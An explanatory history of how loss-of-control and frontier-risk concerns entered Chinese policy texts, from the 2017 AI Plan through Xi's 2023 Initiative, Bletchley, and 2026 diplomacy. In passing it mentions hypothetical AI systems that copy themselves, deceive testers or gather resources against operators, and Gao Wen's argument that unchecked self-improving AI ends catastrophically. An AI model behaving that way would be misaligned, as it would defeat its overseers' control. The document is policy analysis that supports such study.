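# How loss-of-control and frontier-risk concerns entered Chinese official documents

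## Chinese policy documents and what they said about control before late 2023

Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) is the Chinese policy term for AI systems acting outside effective human command. Chinese officials rarely applied it to AI before 2023. Since then they have used it, or similar wording, in foreign-policy proposals, technical guidance and Party documents. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for better measures "to forestall loss of control", as translated in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, a Californian institute that warns about superhuman AI.

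Analysts disagree about whether this wording reflects worry about the technology, a bid for influence over international rules, or the Party's much older interest in keeping technology under its own supervision. The answer depends partly on what Chinese texts contained before 2023, because much of the later language was already in use by then.

Frontier risk means severe risk from the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as loss of control or help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Catastrophic risk is defined by scale and covers harm at least as large as a major disaster, up to threats to human survival. Some English-language writers use a higher threshold. The Center for AI Safety, in *About AI Risk*, reserves "catastrophic" for risks to human wellbeing on a global scale and "existential" for those that would permanently curtail humanity's potential.

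As late as 2025, the legal scholar Li Qiang found no established definition of loss of control for AI in the Chinese literature. Writing in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Li defined it as occurring when a system fails to operate according to the objectives people intended, or when people can no longer oversee its operation and intervene effectively. Li also borrowed two tests from the international law on armed groups. A state has "overall control" of a group if it pays and arms the group and also organises or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it gave direct orders for the particular act. Applied to AI, the tests distinguish general supervision of a system from command over each of its actions.

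The same glossary entry also applies the word to terrorists gaining knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In that case, the AI model may be doing exactly what its user asks. Readers therefore need the context to tell whether a Chinese warning about *shikong* concerns an AI system that doesn't follow instructions or a person with malicious aims.

### Kinds of document and their force

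In *AI Policy in China*, a talk for the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, Kwan Yee Ng described the country's AI policy as layers ranging from binding regulations to voluntary standards. CCID, a think tank that works for the industry ministry, described a similar hierarchy of laws, ministry rules and guidance in *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a study of AI's ethical risks. Party decisions rank above everything in both hierarchies, and statements to foreign audiences are separate from them.

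| Kind of text | Who issues it | Force | Example up to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decisions and leaders' speeches | Central Committee, Politburo, general secretary | Not law, but ministries must act on them | Politburo meeting, April 2023 |
| Laws | National People's Congress and its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law; no general AI law |
| Ministry rules | CAC, often with other ministries | Binding on the companies in scope | Generative AI measures, July 2023 |
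| Plans | State Council or a ministry | Set goals for officials | New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 |
| Standards and ethical guidance | TC260, expert committees | Mostly voluntary | Ethical norms, 2021 |
| Foreign-policy statements | Foreign Ministry | State a position abroad; create no duties for companies | Position papers, 2021 and 2022 |

More authoritative Chinese policy documents tend to be less precise. Ng ranks the documents of a plenum, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, among the most authoritative indications of the leadership's thinking. But a plenum document may contain only one clause on AI, which officials and commentators then have to interpret. Ministry rules are narrow and detailed, and companies can violate them.

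The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes most of the country's binding rules on AI. It is also the office of a Party commission on cyberspace, so it speaks for both Party and state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC and writes many of the technical standards for AI. Companies may in principle ignore voluntary standards, but Ng notes that the self-assessments developers must complete before registering a model largely follow a TC260 document.

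Other ministries had a larger part in the early years. The State Council, China's cabinet, put the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of carrying out the 2017 Plan, and the ministry's expert committee later wrote the main ethical texts. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology added a three-year action plan for the AI industry. This division of labour meant that the science ministry's experts were writing about human control of AI by 2021, while the power to make companies act on AI services lay mostly with the CAC, which was responsible for online content.

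### Set phrases

Chinese officials repeat approved set phrases (提法, *tifa*) from document to document. Because drafters copy so much, an added word, or an old phrase moved to a higher-ranking text, can reveal a decision that no official has announced.

The set phrase for AI is "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The State Council used it in the 2017 Plan, and Xi used it at a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018. The following year, TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) opened its preface with Xi's words. By then the science ministry's experts had put the phrase into the preamble of their governance principles. Industry picked up the shorter form, "secure/safe and controllable". A semi-official alliance of AI companies used it in a draft pledge of self-discipline, and New America's *Translation* of that pledge interprets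 the wording as a sign that the alliance meant to fit in with Chinese digital policy generally. In October 2023 Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement on world AI rules, which listed fairness alongside the three earlier qualities, as the preface to CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) shows.

Whole clauses were also reused from earlier documents. CCID's study quotes a passage from the October 2023 initiative that makes the common wellbeing of humanity the goal of AI development, and social security and respect for human rights and interests its precondition. Both clauses match the June 2019 principles word for word, so foreign readers who took them as a new position in 2023 were mistaken.

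Small differences in wording can also mean nothing. When the expert committee released *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the Chinese original of those principles, its announcement gave the set phrase as "safe, controllable and reliable", while the principles printed directly below gave it as "safe, reliable and controllable". No one has based a theory on the different order, nor should they. A change in wording deserves attention when officials repeat it or when it appears in a document signed by someone more senior.

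### *Anquan* and "controllable"

*Anquan* (安全) is the ordinary Chinese word for both safety and security. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), the Carnegie analyst Matt Sheehan points out that it can refer to the extreme risks English speakers associate with "AI safety", to the cybersecurity of a model, or to the policing of politically sensitive content. Translators have to choose between the two English words, and the Georgetown University team that translated the TC260 white paper into English used "security" wherever the case was debatable. Another team could have used "safety" in the same passages.

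Chinese institutions use the term's full range of meanings, so its breadth matters beyond translation. DigiChina's *Translation* shows that an AI security white paper by CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, includes information censorship and public opinion monitoring among AI's security applications. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, found the same priorities in standards that the CAC released in 2025 in the name of AI safety, which put violations of "core socialist values" at the top of a list of 31 main risks.

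*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", can refer to different kinds of control. In its technical sense, people can inspect a system, correct it and switch it off. In its political sense, the Party and the state supervise the technology and its effects on society. Sheehan reads the leadership's set phrase mainly in the political sense, arguing that for years the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI much more than to the technical safety of the systems. In industrial policy, the compound *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable", describes chips and software that no foreign government can cut off. A promise of controllable AI may carry any of these meanings, and Chinese drafters seldom specify which.

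### The 2017 Plan and the texts of 2019

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*, 2017), issued in July 2017, set the goal of making China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. Most of the plan concerns research, industry and talent, but one paragraph covers risk. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council lists changes in employment, effects on legal and social theories, violations of privacy, and challenges to international relations and norms as possible problems. It then promises to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI".

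The word "controllable" appears twice more, with different emphases. A passage on strategy calls for China to occupy the "technological commanding heights" and, in the same sentence, for applications to be "secure and controllable", which is close to the language of self-reliance. The section on supervision calls for AI to stay within a secure and controllable sphere, and says officials should watch employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The Plan also treats AI as a means of control, recommending it for detecting changes in "group cognition" and psychology in good time to help maintain social stability.

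In the Plan, the State Council also called for more study of "robot alienation and safety supervision", which it described as a major problem common to all countries. The Chinese word for alienation (异化, *yihua*) can describe a creation that becomes foreign or hostile to its makers, so the drafters may have had in mind machines that depart from their intended purpose. They did not explain the phrase, and the rest of the supervision section does not develop it. The section does include ideas needed for later safety texts, including an early warning mechanism, test methods, and attention to uncertainty and interpretability (how well people can understand why a system acts as it does), but the State Council did not connect any of them to a system that resists its operators or exceeds their ability to control it.

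Two sets of AI principles followed within a month of each other in 2019. A group of Beijing research institutions released the first on 25 May. *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, 2019) encouraged continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and of superintelligence. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was the lead drafter, and the text had no government rank. On 17 June the science ministry's National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee issued the national version, *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The last of its eight principles also calls for continued research on "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", but does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Another principle, "secure and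 controllable", uses "controllable" in the technical sense, meaning that people can audit, supervise and trace AI systems.

TC260's white paper of October 2019 shows that Chinese standards experts knew the foreign debate. The working group behind it included Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese arm of IBM. The paper's survey of ethical guidelines lists the Asilomar principles that AI researchers drew up in California in 2017, including "human control" and "non-subversion". It also reports a British parliamentary committee's rule that nobody should give AI autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

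Their own analysis of risk stayed closer to ordinary security work, covering manipulated inputs, poisoned training data, stolen models, bias and privacy. They came nearest to loss of control in a passage on "emergence" and "autonomy", which said that neural networks show collective behaviour that no single rule determines and can learn from unlabelled data "without the intervention of programmers". They concluded that such algorithms become black boxes that are hard to explain, and that people may not trust them in finance, healthcare or transport.

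### Human control in the texts of 2021 and 2022

The term "loss of control" entered Chinese technical guidance before 2023, though few people noticed. In January 2021 TC260 issued a practice guide on AI's ethical security risks that listed loss-of-control risk (失控性风险) first among five kinds, ahead of social harm, infringement of rights, discrimination and unclear responsibility. CCID was still using these categories in 2025, and defined loss-of-control risk as AI behaviour and effects that go beyond what people have preset, understood and can control. Li Qiang's remark about the missing definition therefore needs some qualification. CCID's category also covers more than AI systems acting on their own, since it includes the weakening of people's abilities as they hand their thinking to machines. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, mentioned social values, individual rights,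 fairness and responsibility in its summary of the 2021 guide, but left out loss of control.

The clearest statement came that September in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), where the science ministry's committee wrote, "Ensure that AI is always under human control." The sentence closes an article on controllability and trustworthiness that gives people the right to make decisions with full autonomy, to accept or refuse an AI service, and to withdraw from an interaction with AI or terminate an AI system's operation at any time. The committee set out no means of enforcement or penalties.

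The significance of that sentence is disputable. Sheehan calls it the first hint that concern about frontier AI was entering policy, but adds that it was soft law from a single ministry. Xinmei Shen's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* reported the norms at the time as a matter of user rights and data control that suited Beijing's campaign against large technology companies. Shen's reading fits the text better. The committee named privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness as the concerns it had weighed, most of the rights in the article are those of a consumer using an app, and a later clause warns against both exaggerating and underestimating ethical risks. Sheehan's reading has some support because the committee's chair, the policy scholar Xue Lan, put his name to a paper on extreme AI risks two years later. The wording was at least broad enough for others to give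 it a stronger meaning. It also lasted. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), a translation of newer TC260 ethics guidance, has a principle headed "Ensure Control and Trustworthiness: Control Remains with Humans".

Chinese diplomats used similar language in arms control talks. In December 2021 the Foreign Ministry submitted a position paper on military AI to the conference reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty under which states have been discussing autonomous weapons. The paper, which did not cover civilian models, called on states to keep relevant weapon systems under human control and ensure that people could suspend them at any time.

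In November 2022, the ministry sent the parties to the same convention a second position paper, on the ethics of AI in general. The ministry wanted researchers to avoid immature technologies that might have serious consequences and to always keep AI under human control. Sheehan traces the sentence on human control in the October 2023 initiative to the science ministry's norms. The 2022 paper is probably the closer source, since it was a diplomatic document that already contained the sentence and linked it to research and development. Neither position paper described how a civilian AI system might get out of control or placed a duty on a Chinese company.

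### Domestic rules and Party signals to September 2023

The binding rules of these years focused on content rather than control. The CAC's first two regulations aimed at AI covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and required providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations of their algorithms. Sheehan explains that the purpose was to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic and social rights.

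The release of ChatGPT by the American company OpenAI in November 2022 brought the subject to the Politburo, the Party's top body of about two dozen leaders. At an economic meeting on 28 April 2023, its members called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), for an environment that favours innovation, and for attention to preventing risks, in that order. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* is the standard Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, but it can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind behind ChatGPT. The published summary does not make clear which the leaders meant, and it names no specific risk. A month later, the Party's National Security Commission, chaired by Xi, called for better security governance of network data and AI, again without details. Of the period's texts that touched on the dangers of advanced AI, these came from the most senior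 bodies and were the least specific.

The generative AI measures, which the CAC and six other bodies published in July 2023, were far more specific. CCID calls them the world's first dedicated legislation on the security risks of generative AI. Providers must uphold core socialist values and must not generate content that incites subversion, harms national unity or spreads false and harmful information. They are also responsible for the legality of their training data. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise society must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The measures also encourage the use of secure and trustworthy chips and software, a minor instance of the self-reliance theme.

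The generative AI rules do not mention loss of control, and their scope would have made it hard to include. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. They would not cover a model that misbehaved during training or inside a company. Ng sees more potential in the rules' procedures than in their content, because regulators who came to worry about AI helping with biological weapons could add that subject to the self-assessments developers already file.

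In September 2023, the science ministry and other departments adopted trial measures on ethics review that dealt more directly with the technology itself. The measures require an additional expert review for certain kinds of research, including the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that carry risks to safety or health. This requirement does not address the risk of a general-purpose model working against the people in charge of it.

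### The baseline in autumn 2023

By then, Chinese institutions were using "controllable" in different senses. The CAC used it mainly to mean that a company could answer for what its service showed the public. Industrial planners used it for technology that served national goals and did not depend on foreigners. In the ethics texts, it meant that people kept the right to decide and to switch a system off. Technical standards treated it mostly as a matter of security and robustness, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, which introduced Concordia AI's October 2023 survey. But the survey found one 2023 document in which the country's top AI standards body referred to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

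Outside China's domestic regulations, people were already discussing control more directly. *AI Safety in China #1*, a newsletter on the mid-2023 debate, reported that Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, had warned about losing control of advanced AI, and that a Chinese diplomat had advocated human control at the UN Security Council.

Chinese documents had already used the phrases "human control" and "safe, reliable and controllable" by September 2023, so neither phrase alone makes a later text new. Xi himself had used the second in 2018. Calls for human control of AI had come from an expert committee and the Foreign Ministry, so one from Xi would be new because of his rank. A description of the danger would also be new, because officials had not yet explained how a general-purpose model might copy itself, deceive its testers or gather resources against its operators' wishes.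 The largest change would be a binding duty on developers to test for such behaviour before releasing a model to the public, with consequences for failing.

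## How the language entered China's foreign-policy texts

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, spoke up for human control of AI at a UN Security Council briefing on 18 July 2023. Britain, then Council president, had arranged the briefing. According to Security Council Report's preview, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it was the Council's first formal meeting on AI. The invited speakers included Zeng Yi, lead drafter of the 2019 Beijing principles, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic.

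Zhang (2023), in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and that its effects might exceed "human cognitive boundaries". He wanted governments to build warning and response mechanisms and to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". He also wanted them to test AI throughout its life cycle, so that people could still "press the stop button at critical moments". He added that leading technology companies should avoid developing or using technologies that might have serious negative consequences.

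Zhang did not explain how people might lose control. He listed privacy, false information, inequality and jobs as current concerns. He called misuse, including by terrorists and extremists, a significant threat to international peace.

Much of the speech was about power between states. Zhang accused "a certain developed country", plainly the United States, of seeking "technological hegemony" by forming "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' technological development. He wanted the UN to coordinate AI governance and developing countries to have more say in it, and he defended each country's right to govern AI according to its own conditions. Chinese diplomats have repeated these demands since, usually at greater length than they discuss keeping AI under control.

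An ambassador's speech commits nobody to anything, so it can include images such as wild horses and stop buttons. The document that Xi presented three months later included neither image.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The official English text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has a preamble and eleven points. China did not negotiate the text with other governments, so it is good evidence of what Beijing chose to emphasise.

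The Initiative mentions human control once, in its fifth point. "R&D entities" should make AI more explainable and predictable, improve their data, "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. Most of the Initiative concerns the conduct of countries, but this point gives the duty to developers and lists control among other good engineering practices. The Initiative does not describe how people might lose control, set a test for whether they still have it, or specify consequences for developers who fail to ensure it. The ministry had already used the sentence in its 2022 position paper, but Xi had not put his name to it until the Initiative.

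The same point begins with a proposal for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". The text pairs this with tiered management, which means sorting AI systems by potential harm and regulating the higher tiers more strictly. It doesn't specify which risks would count or who would run the tests. Such a system could test for knowledge of biological weapons or for politically unwelcome answers. Later Chinese texts repeated this proposal more faithfully than the line on human control.

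The Initiative addresses misuse in its third point, where the ministry calls on countries to stop terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups from using AI maliciously. The point mentions no particular weapon. Although *shikong* can cover both misuse and machines acting on their own, the Initiative addresses the two separately.

The English text does not contain the terms "catastrophic", "existential", "extinction", "loss of control" or "frontier". Its strongest general warning is of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges", although the preamble also says that AI governance "bears on the future of humanity". The word "align" appears once, in a diplomatic call to align AI development with common human values such as peace, justice and democracy, and does not refer to alignment in the technical sense.

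The language about other countries' behaviour is much sharper. In the fourth point, the ministry opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The United States had tightened its limits on exports of AI chips to China on 17 October, the day before Xi announced the Initiative. But the text would have taken more than a day to write, and the first of these controls dated from a year earlier, so the clause is better read as a response to the whole policy than to that week's rule. International Business Times led its report on the Initiative with the call for "equal rights" in developing AI, which was probably the message Beijing hoped developing countries would take from it.

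In the last point, China also calls for a greater voice for developing countries and supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. Zhang (2023) promptly asked the UN, in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, to circulate the Initiative as a document of the General Assembly, where developing countries hold most of the votes.

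### What China signed at Bletchley

Two weeks after Xi's announcement, Chinese officials accepted much stronger wording at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where China, 27 other countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, uses terms that the Initiative lacks. It names "frontier" AI as a particular source of risk, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and singles out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also warns of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not.

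China's delegates said something different when they spoke for themselves. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, addressed the opening session. *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), a report by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, quotes Wu on developing AI for good and ensuring social security, in phrases taken directly from the Initiative. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, by the state news agency Xinhua, focuses on promoting the Initiative and winning developing countries a larger role. It refers to risk management in general terms but does not mention that anyone at Bletchley discussed catastrophic harm or frontier models.

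The declaration was easy for China to sign. It imposed no enforceable duties, and its participants accepted that countries might classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also promised to work through existing international forums and mentioned the development gap. Being included in a Western-led summit was also valuable in itself to the Chinese government, which objected to exclusive groups of countries.

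The signature is therefore evidence that Beijing did not object to the idea of catastrophic AI risk, but weaker evidence that Chinese officials were worried about it. Still, some of them found the signature useful afterwards. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, cites it alongside the Initiative when discussing future AI risks in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*. Chinese advocates of work on frontier risk could now point to a text that the government had already accepted.

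### Shanghai and Davos

China's next major statement, the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, came from the World AI Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai hosts every July with central government backing. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) says the declaration was meant to extend and implement the Initiative. The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) uses the phrases of a joint agreement, such as "we agree" and "we resolve", but lists no signatories. It is best treated as a text by the Chinese hosts, written so that others could support it.

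The declaration's language on control is weaker than the Initiative's. The hosts kept the set phrase about reliability and controllability and the line about technologies that people can review, monitor and trace, but left out the neighbouring clause on keeping AI always under human control. The declaration does mention "human decision-making and supervision", but in a sentence about using AI tools to prevent AI risks, where the phrase refers to how people should supervise those tools. The safety chapter opens with data security and privacy, then recommends testing by risk level and warns about terrorists, disinformation and hacking. It contains nothing like the paragraph on frontier AI that China had signed eight months earlier.

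The complaints about the United States also became milder. The hosts asked countries to "avoid technical barriers" but did not mention monopolies or coercive measures. They called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and welcomed more cooperation among developing countries. The softer tone on both subjects suits a document meant to attract as much support as possible. China was winning such support in New York the same week. On 1 July, Fu writes, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with the support of more than 140 countries.

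In January 2025 a much more senior official compared AI to a car on an expressway. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, was answering a question after his speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said that a driver who isn't sure the brake works will not feel safe stepping on the gas, according to an official summary, Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). The speech itself, Ding's *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (2025), contained no such warning and described AI as an economic opportunity and a still-widening gap between rich and poor countries.

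Ding used the brake to argue that regulation lets China go faster, though foreign readers can easily take it as a call for caution. He went on to express confidence that the country's existing rules and institutions could manage AI. He also spoke of a "gray rhino", a term for a large and obvious danger that people neglect. He meant what global AI governance would become if countries fell into "disorderly competition", not a machine out of control. As a remedy, he proposed a central role for the UN, which he credited with managing nuclear safety and biosecurity. Ding, a Standing Committee member, was publicly comparing AI with nuclear and biological hazards, which implies that it could do great harm. He did not describe that harm, apart from mentioning Pandora's box.

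Six months later WAIC produced a longer text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). AI safety is the tenth of its thirteen points, after infrastructure, data, energy and the use of AI in public services. The plan mentions "unprecedented risks and challenges" but again does not use the phrases "human control" or "loss of control". It uses the word "frontier" only to describe AI as a new frontier in human development.

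The plan is nonetheless more practical about safety than the Initiative. It adds proposals to share information about AI safety threats, develop emergency response, and research ways to make models more interpretable. A later point, on helping developing countries, proposes platforms for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments. Officials could use all of these measures to deal with a model that had escaped its operators, but equally to deal with a leak of personal data. Between 2023 and 2025, the conference texts came to focus less on why AI might be dangerous and more on how governments might respond together.

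Most of the plan is for the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. It promises help with computing power, clean energy, training and joint laboratories, and calls for removing technology barriers. It also supports two new UN bodies: a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang (not the legal scholar quoted earlier) warned of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a new international organisation based in Shanghai, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

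### Nuclear weapons and military AI

The phrase "human control" persisted more in texts about weapons. On 16 November 2024 Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima, and the two "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

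Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the two governments' separate accounts side by side. The Chinese account includes the nuclear sentence but omits two points in the American one, that the leaders saw a need to address the risks of AI systems and that they wanted prudence in developing military AI. Anyone comparing only these two documents would conclude that Beijing had accepted the nuclear sentence and dropped the other two points.

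That conclusion would be wrong. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted its main English account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), at 8:28 a.m. on 17 November. By 12:04 it had posted a spokesperson's longer version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both missing points. The ministry probably dropped them from the main account when shortening a long text.

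Some of the shared wording seems to be Chinese in origin. In the Initiative, the ministry had asked major countries to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to AI "in the military field". The White House account of Lima used the same two adjectives and the same slightly awkward "in the military field". Influence also ran the other way, since at Bletchley China signed language about frontier risk that its own texts lacked.

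The nuclear sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, not AI that warns of an attack or advises a commander. It also doesn't address whether a civilian model might escape its developers' control. The leaders announced no way to check compliance. At the same meeting, Xi objected to "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's term for its technology restrictions, and named China's right to development as a red line. Biden replied that the United States would continue to prevent advanced technology from being used against its security.

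A year later, the Chinese government set out its position alone in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, its first since 2005. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, a comparison of the white papers by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, notes that the new one has a full chapter on governing "emerging fields", including outer space, cyberspace and AI. In the AI section of the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government insists on "human primacy" in war. It says that people must bear ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions".

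Those last words come closer than anything in the Initiative to describing a system that acts without a command, but they apply to weapons. The white paper's chapter on chemical weapons contains a rarer admission, that security concerns are "becoming increasingly prominent" where AI meets dual-use chemicals, which have ordinary industrial uses but can also go into weapons. The government did not say whether it meant chatbots, laboratory software or something else, but AI's role in chemical weapons is one of the specific dangers that Western companies test their most capable models for. The chapter on biosecurity warns that people may misuse new biotechnologies but doesn't mention AI.

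The government again raised control alongside other issues. It wrote that rules made by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universal ones, called for an end to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", and declared that China would not join an AI arms race. In the same sentence as that pledge, it said China is advancing its "military intelligence", meaning its armed forces' use of AI. This implies that the government considers human control of weapons compatible with acquiring many of them.

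### A new organisation and new talks in 2026

Li Qiang's proposal became a treaty on 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African states among the founders. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

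The organisation's declared purpose has little to do with concerns about control. According to the summary in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), members will promote cooperation and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary omits the familiar term "controllable", which Xi used in his WAIC speech the next day. In that speech he also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. A member state could raise loss of control in Shanghai, but so far most members have been offered training and a vote.

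The new body is also in tension with China's support for the UN. In 2023 the ministry favoured discussing an AI institution within the UN framework, but the 2026 agreement creates an independent organisation. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the Chinese business publication Caixin described the organisation as an effort to shape governance outside the UN system. Chinese officials can answer that members follow the purposes of the UN Charter and that Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

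Two months before that ceremony, President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, said that he and President Xi Jinping had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". Guo spoke of development, better governance and the common welfare of the international community, but did not mention any risks. American and Chinese officials had already held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. Planning for a second round stopped after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

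Most of the public language about danger came from the American side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out a protocol to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He also said that the United States was able to talk because it was ahead, and that it would build American values into its best practices and spread them around the world. The Fudan University analysis points out that both governments can accept terrorists and criminals as the threat, since this does not restrict their own military programmes. It also fits what Beijing had been saying for years. Zhang raised terrorist misuse in July 2023, and both the Initiative and the Shanghai Declaration have clauses on it, so an agreement on that subject would require no change in China's position.

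The AI dialogue was closely linked to chip exports and trade. Around the time of the visit, Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to about ten Chinese companies. The Fudan analysis calls the chip question the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in the dialogue. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Bessent discussed trade and AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, ahead of Xi's summit with Trump. China's Commerce Ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", in the words of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials therefore discussed AI risk within the same negotiations that dealt with tariffs.

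By November the plans were a little more concrete. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent's announcement of a new dialogue, and the Russian agency's Chinese service gave more of the speech. Bessent said that Washington and Beijing were setting up direct channels to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents. The Action Plan of 2025 had proposed something similar for all countries in its clauses on information sharing and emergency response. Bessent did not say whether serious incidents would include a model escaping its developer's control, or only attacks by people using one.

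## Scientists and the international dialogues

Chinese scientists were earlier than Chinese officials to describe how AI might escape human control, and they did so in more detail. Several of them also sat on government advisory bodies, so they could have passed the idea on. It is harder to establish whether they did, and the dates rule out some cases where this influence at first seems plausible.

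### The scientists and their access to officials

Gao Wen (高文), who directed a major AI laboratory and was a dean at Peking University, made one of the most explicit early arguments about the risks of AGI in a paper he co-wrote in 2021. According to Sheehan, Gao and his co-authors considered a system that keeps improving itself until it far surpasses human abilities, and argued that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic." Western researchers had debated the same argument for years, but few of them had Gao's connections. He served on several high-level science advisory bodies and had lectured the Politburo at its 2018 study session on AI. The lecture came before the paper, so it is not evidence that the Politburo heard this argument.

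Andrew Yao (姚期智) is perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work he did during thirty years at American universities. In 2004 he returned to China as a dean at Tsinghua University, where he created a very selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI companies. Sheehan dates Yao's first public remarks on AI safety to around 2020 and finds that they became more frequent and urgent in 2023.

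Yao's own remarks can be milder than the statements he signs. In 2025 he said that "several experts" expect people to have difficulty controlling AI once it is smarter than they are, according to Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. He also said that people everywhere could have better lives if AI safety was governed well.

Xue Lan (薛澜), a policy scholar and dean at Tsinghua, had a more direct route into official texts because he chaired the science ministry committee that called in 2021 for AI to always remain under human control. In March 2024 he told the state-run magazine China Newsweek that countries had "obvious common interests" in matters such as loss of control (as translated in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*). He suggested global rules for these dangers, like those for civil aviation safety, while national governments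 might handle the risks of ordinary use. This division would suit Beijing, which could agree to international rules on loss of control without giving foreigners any say over its content rules.

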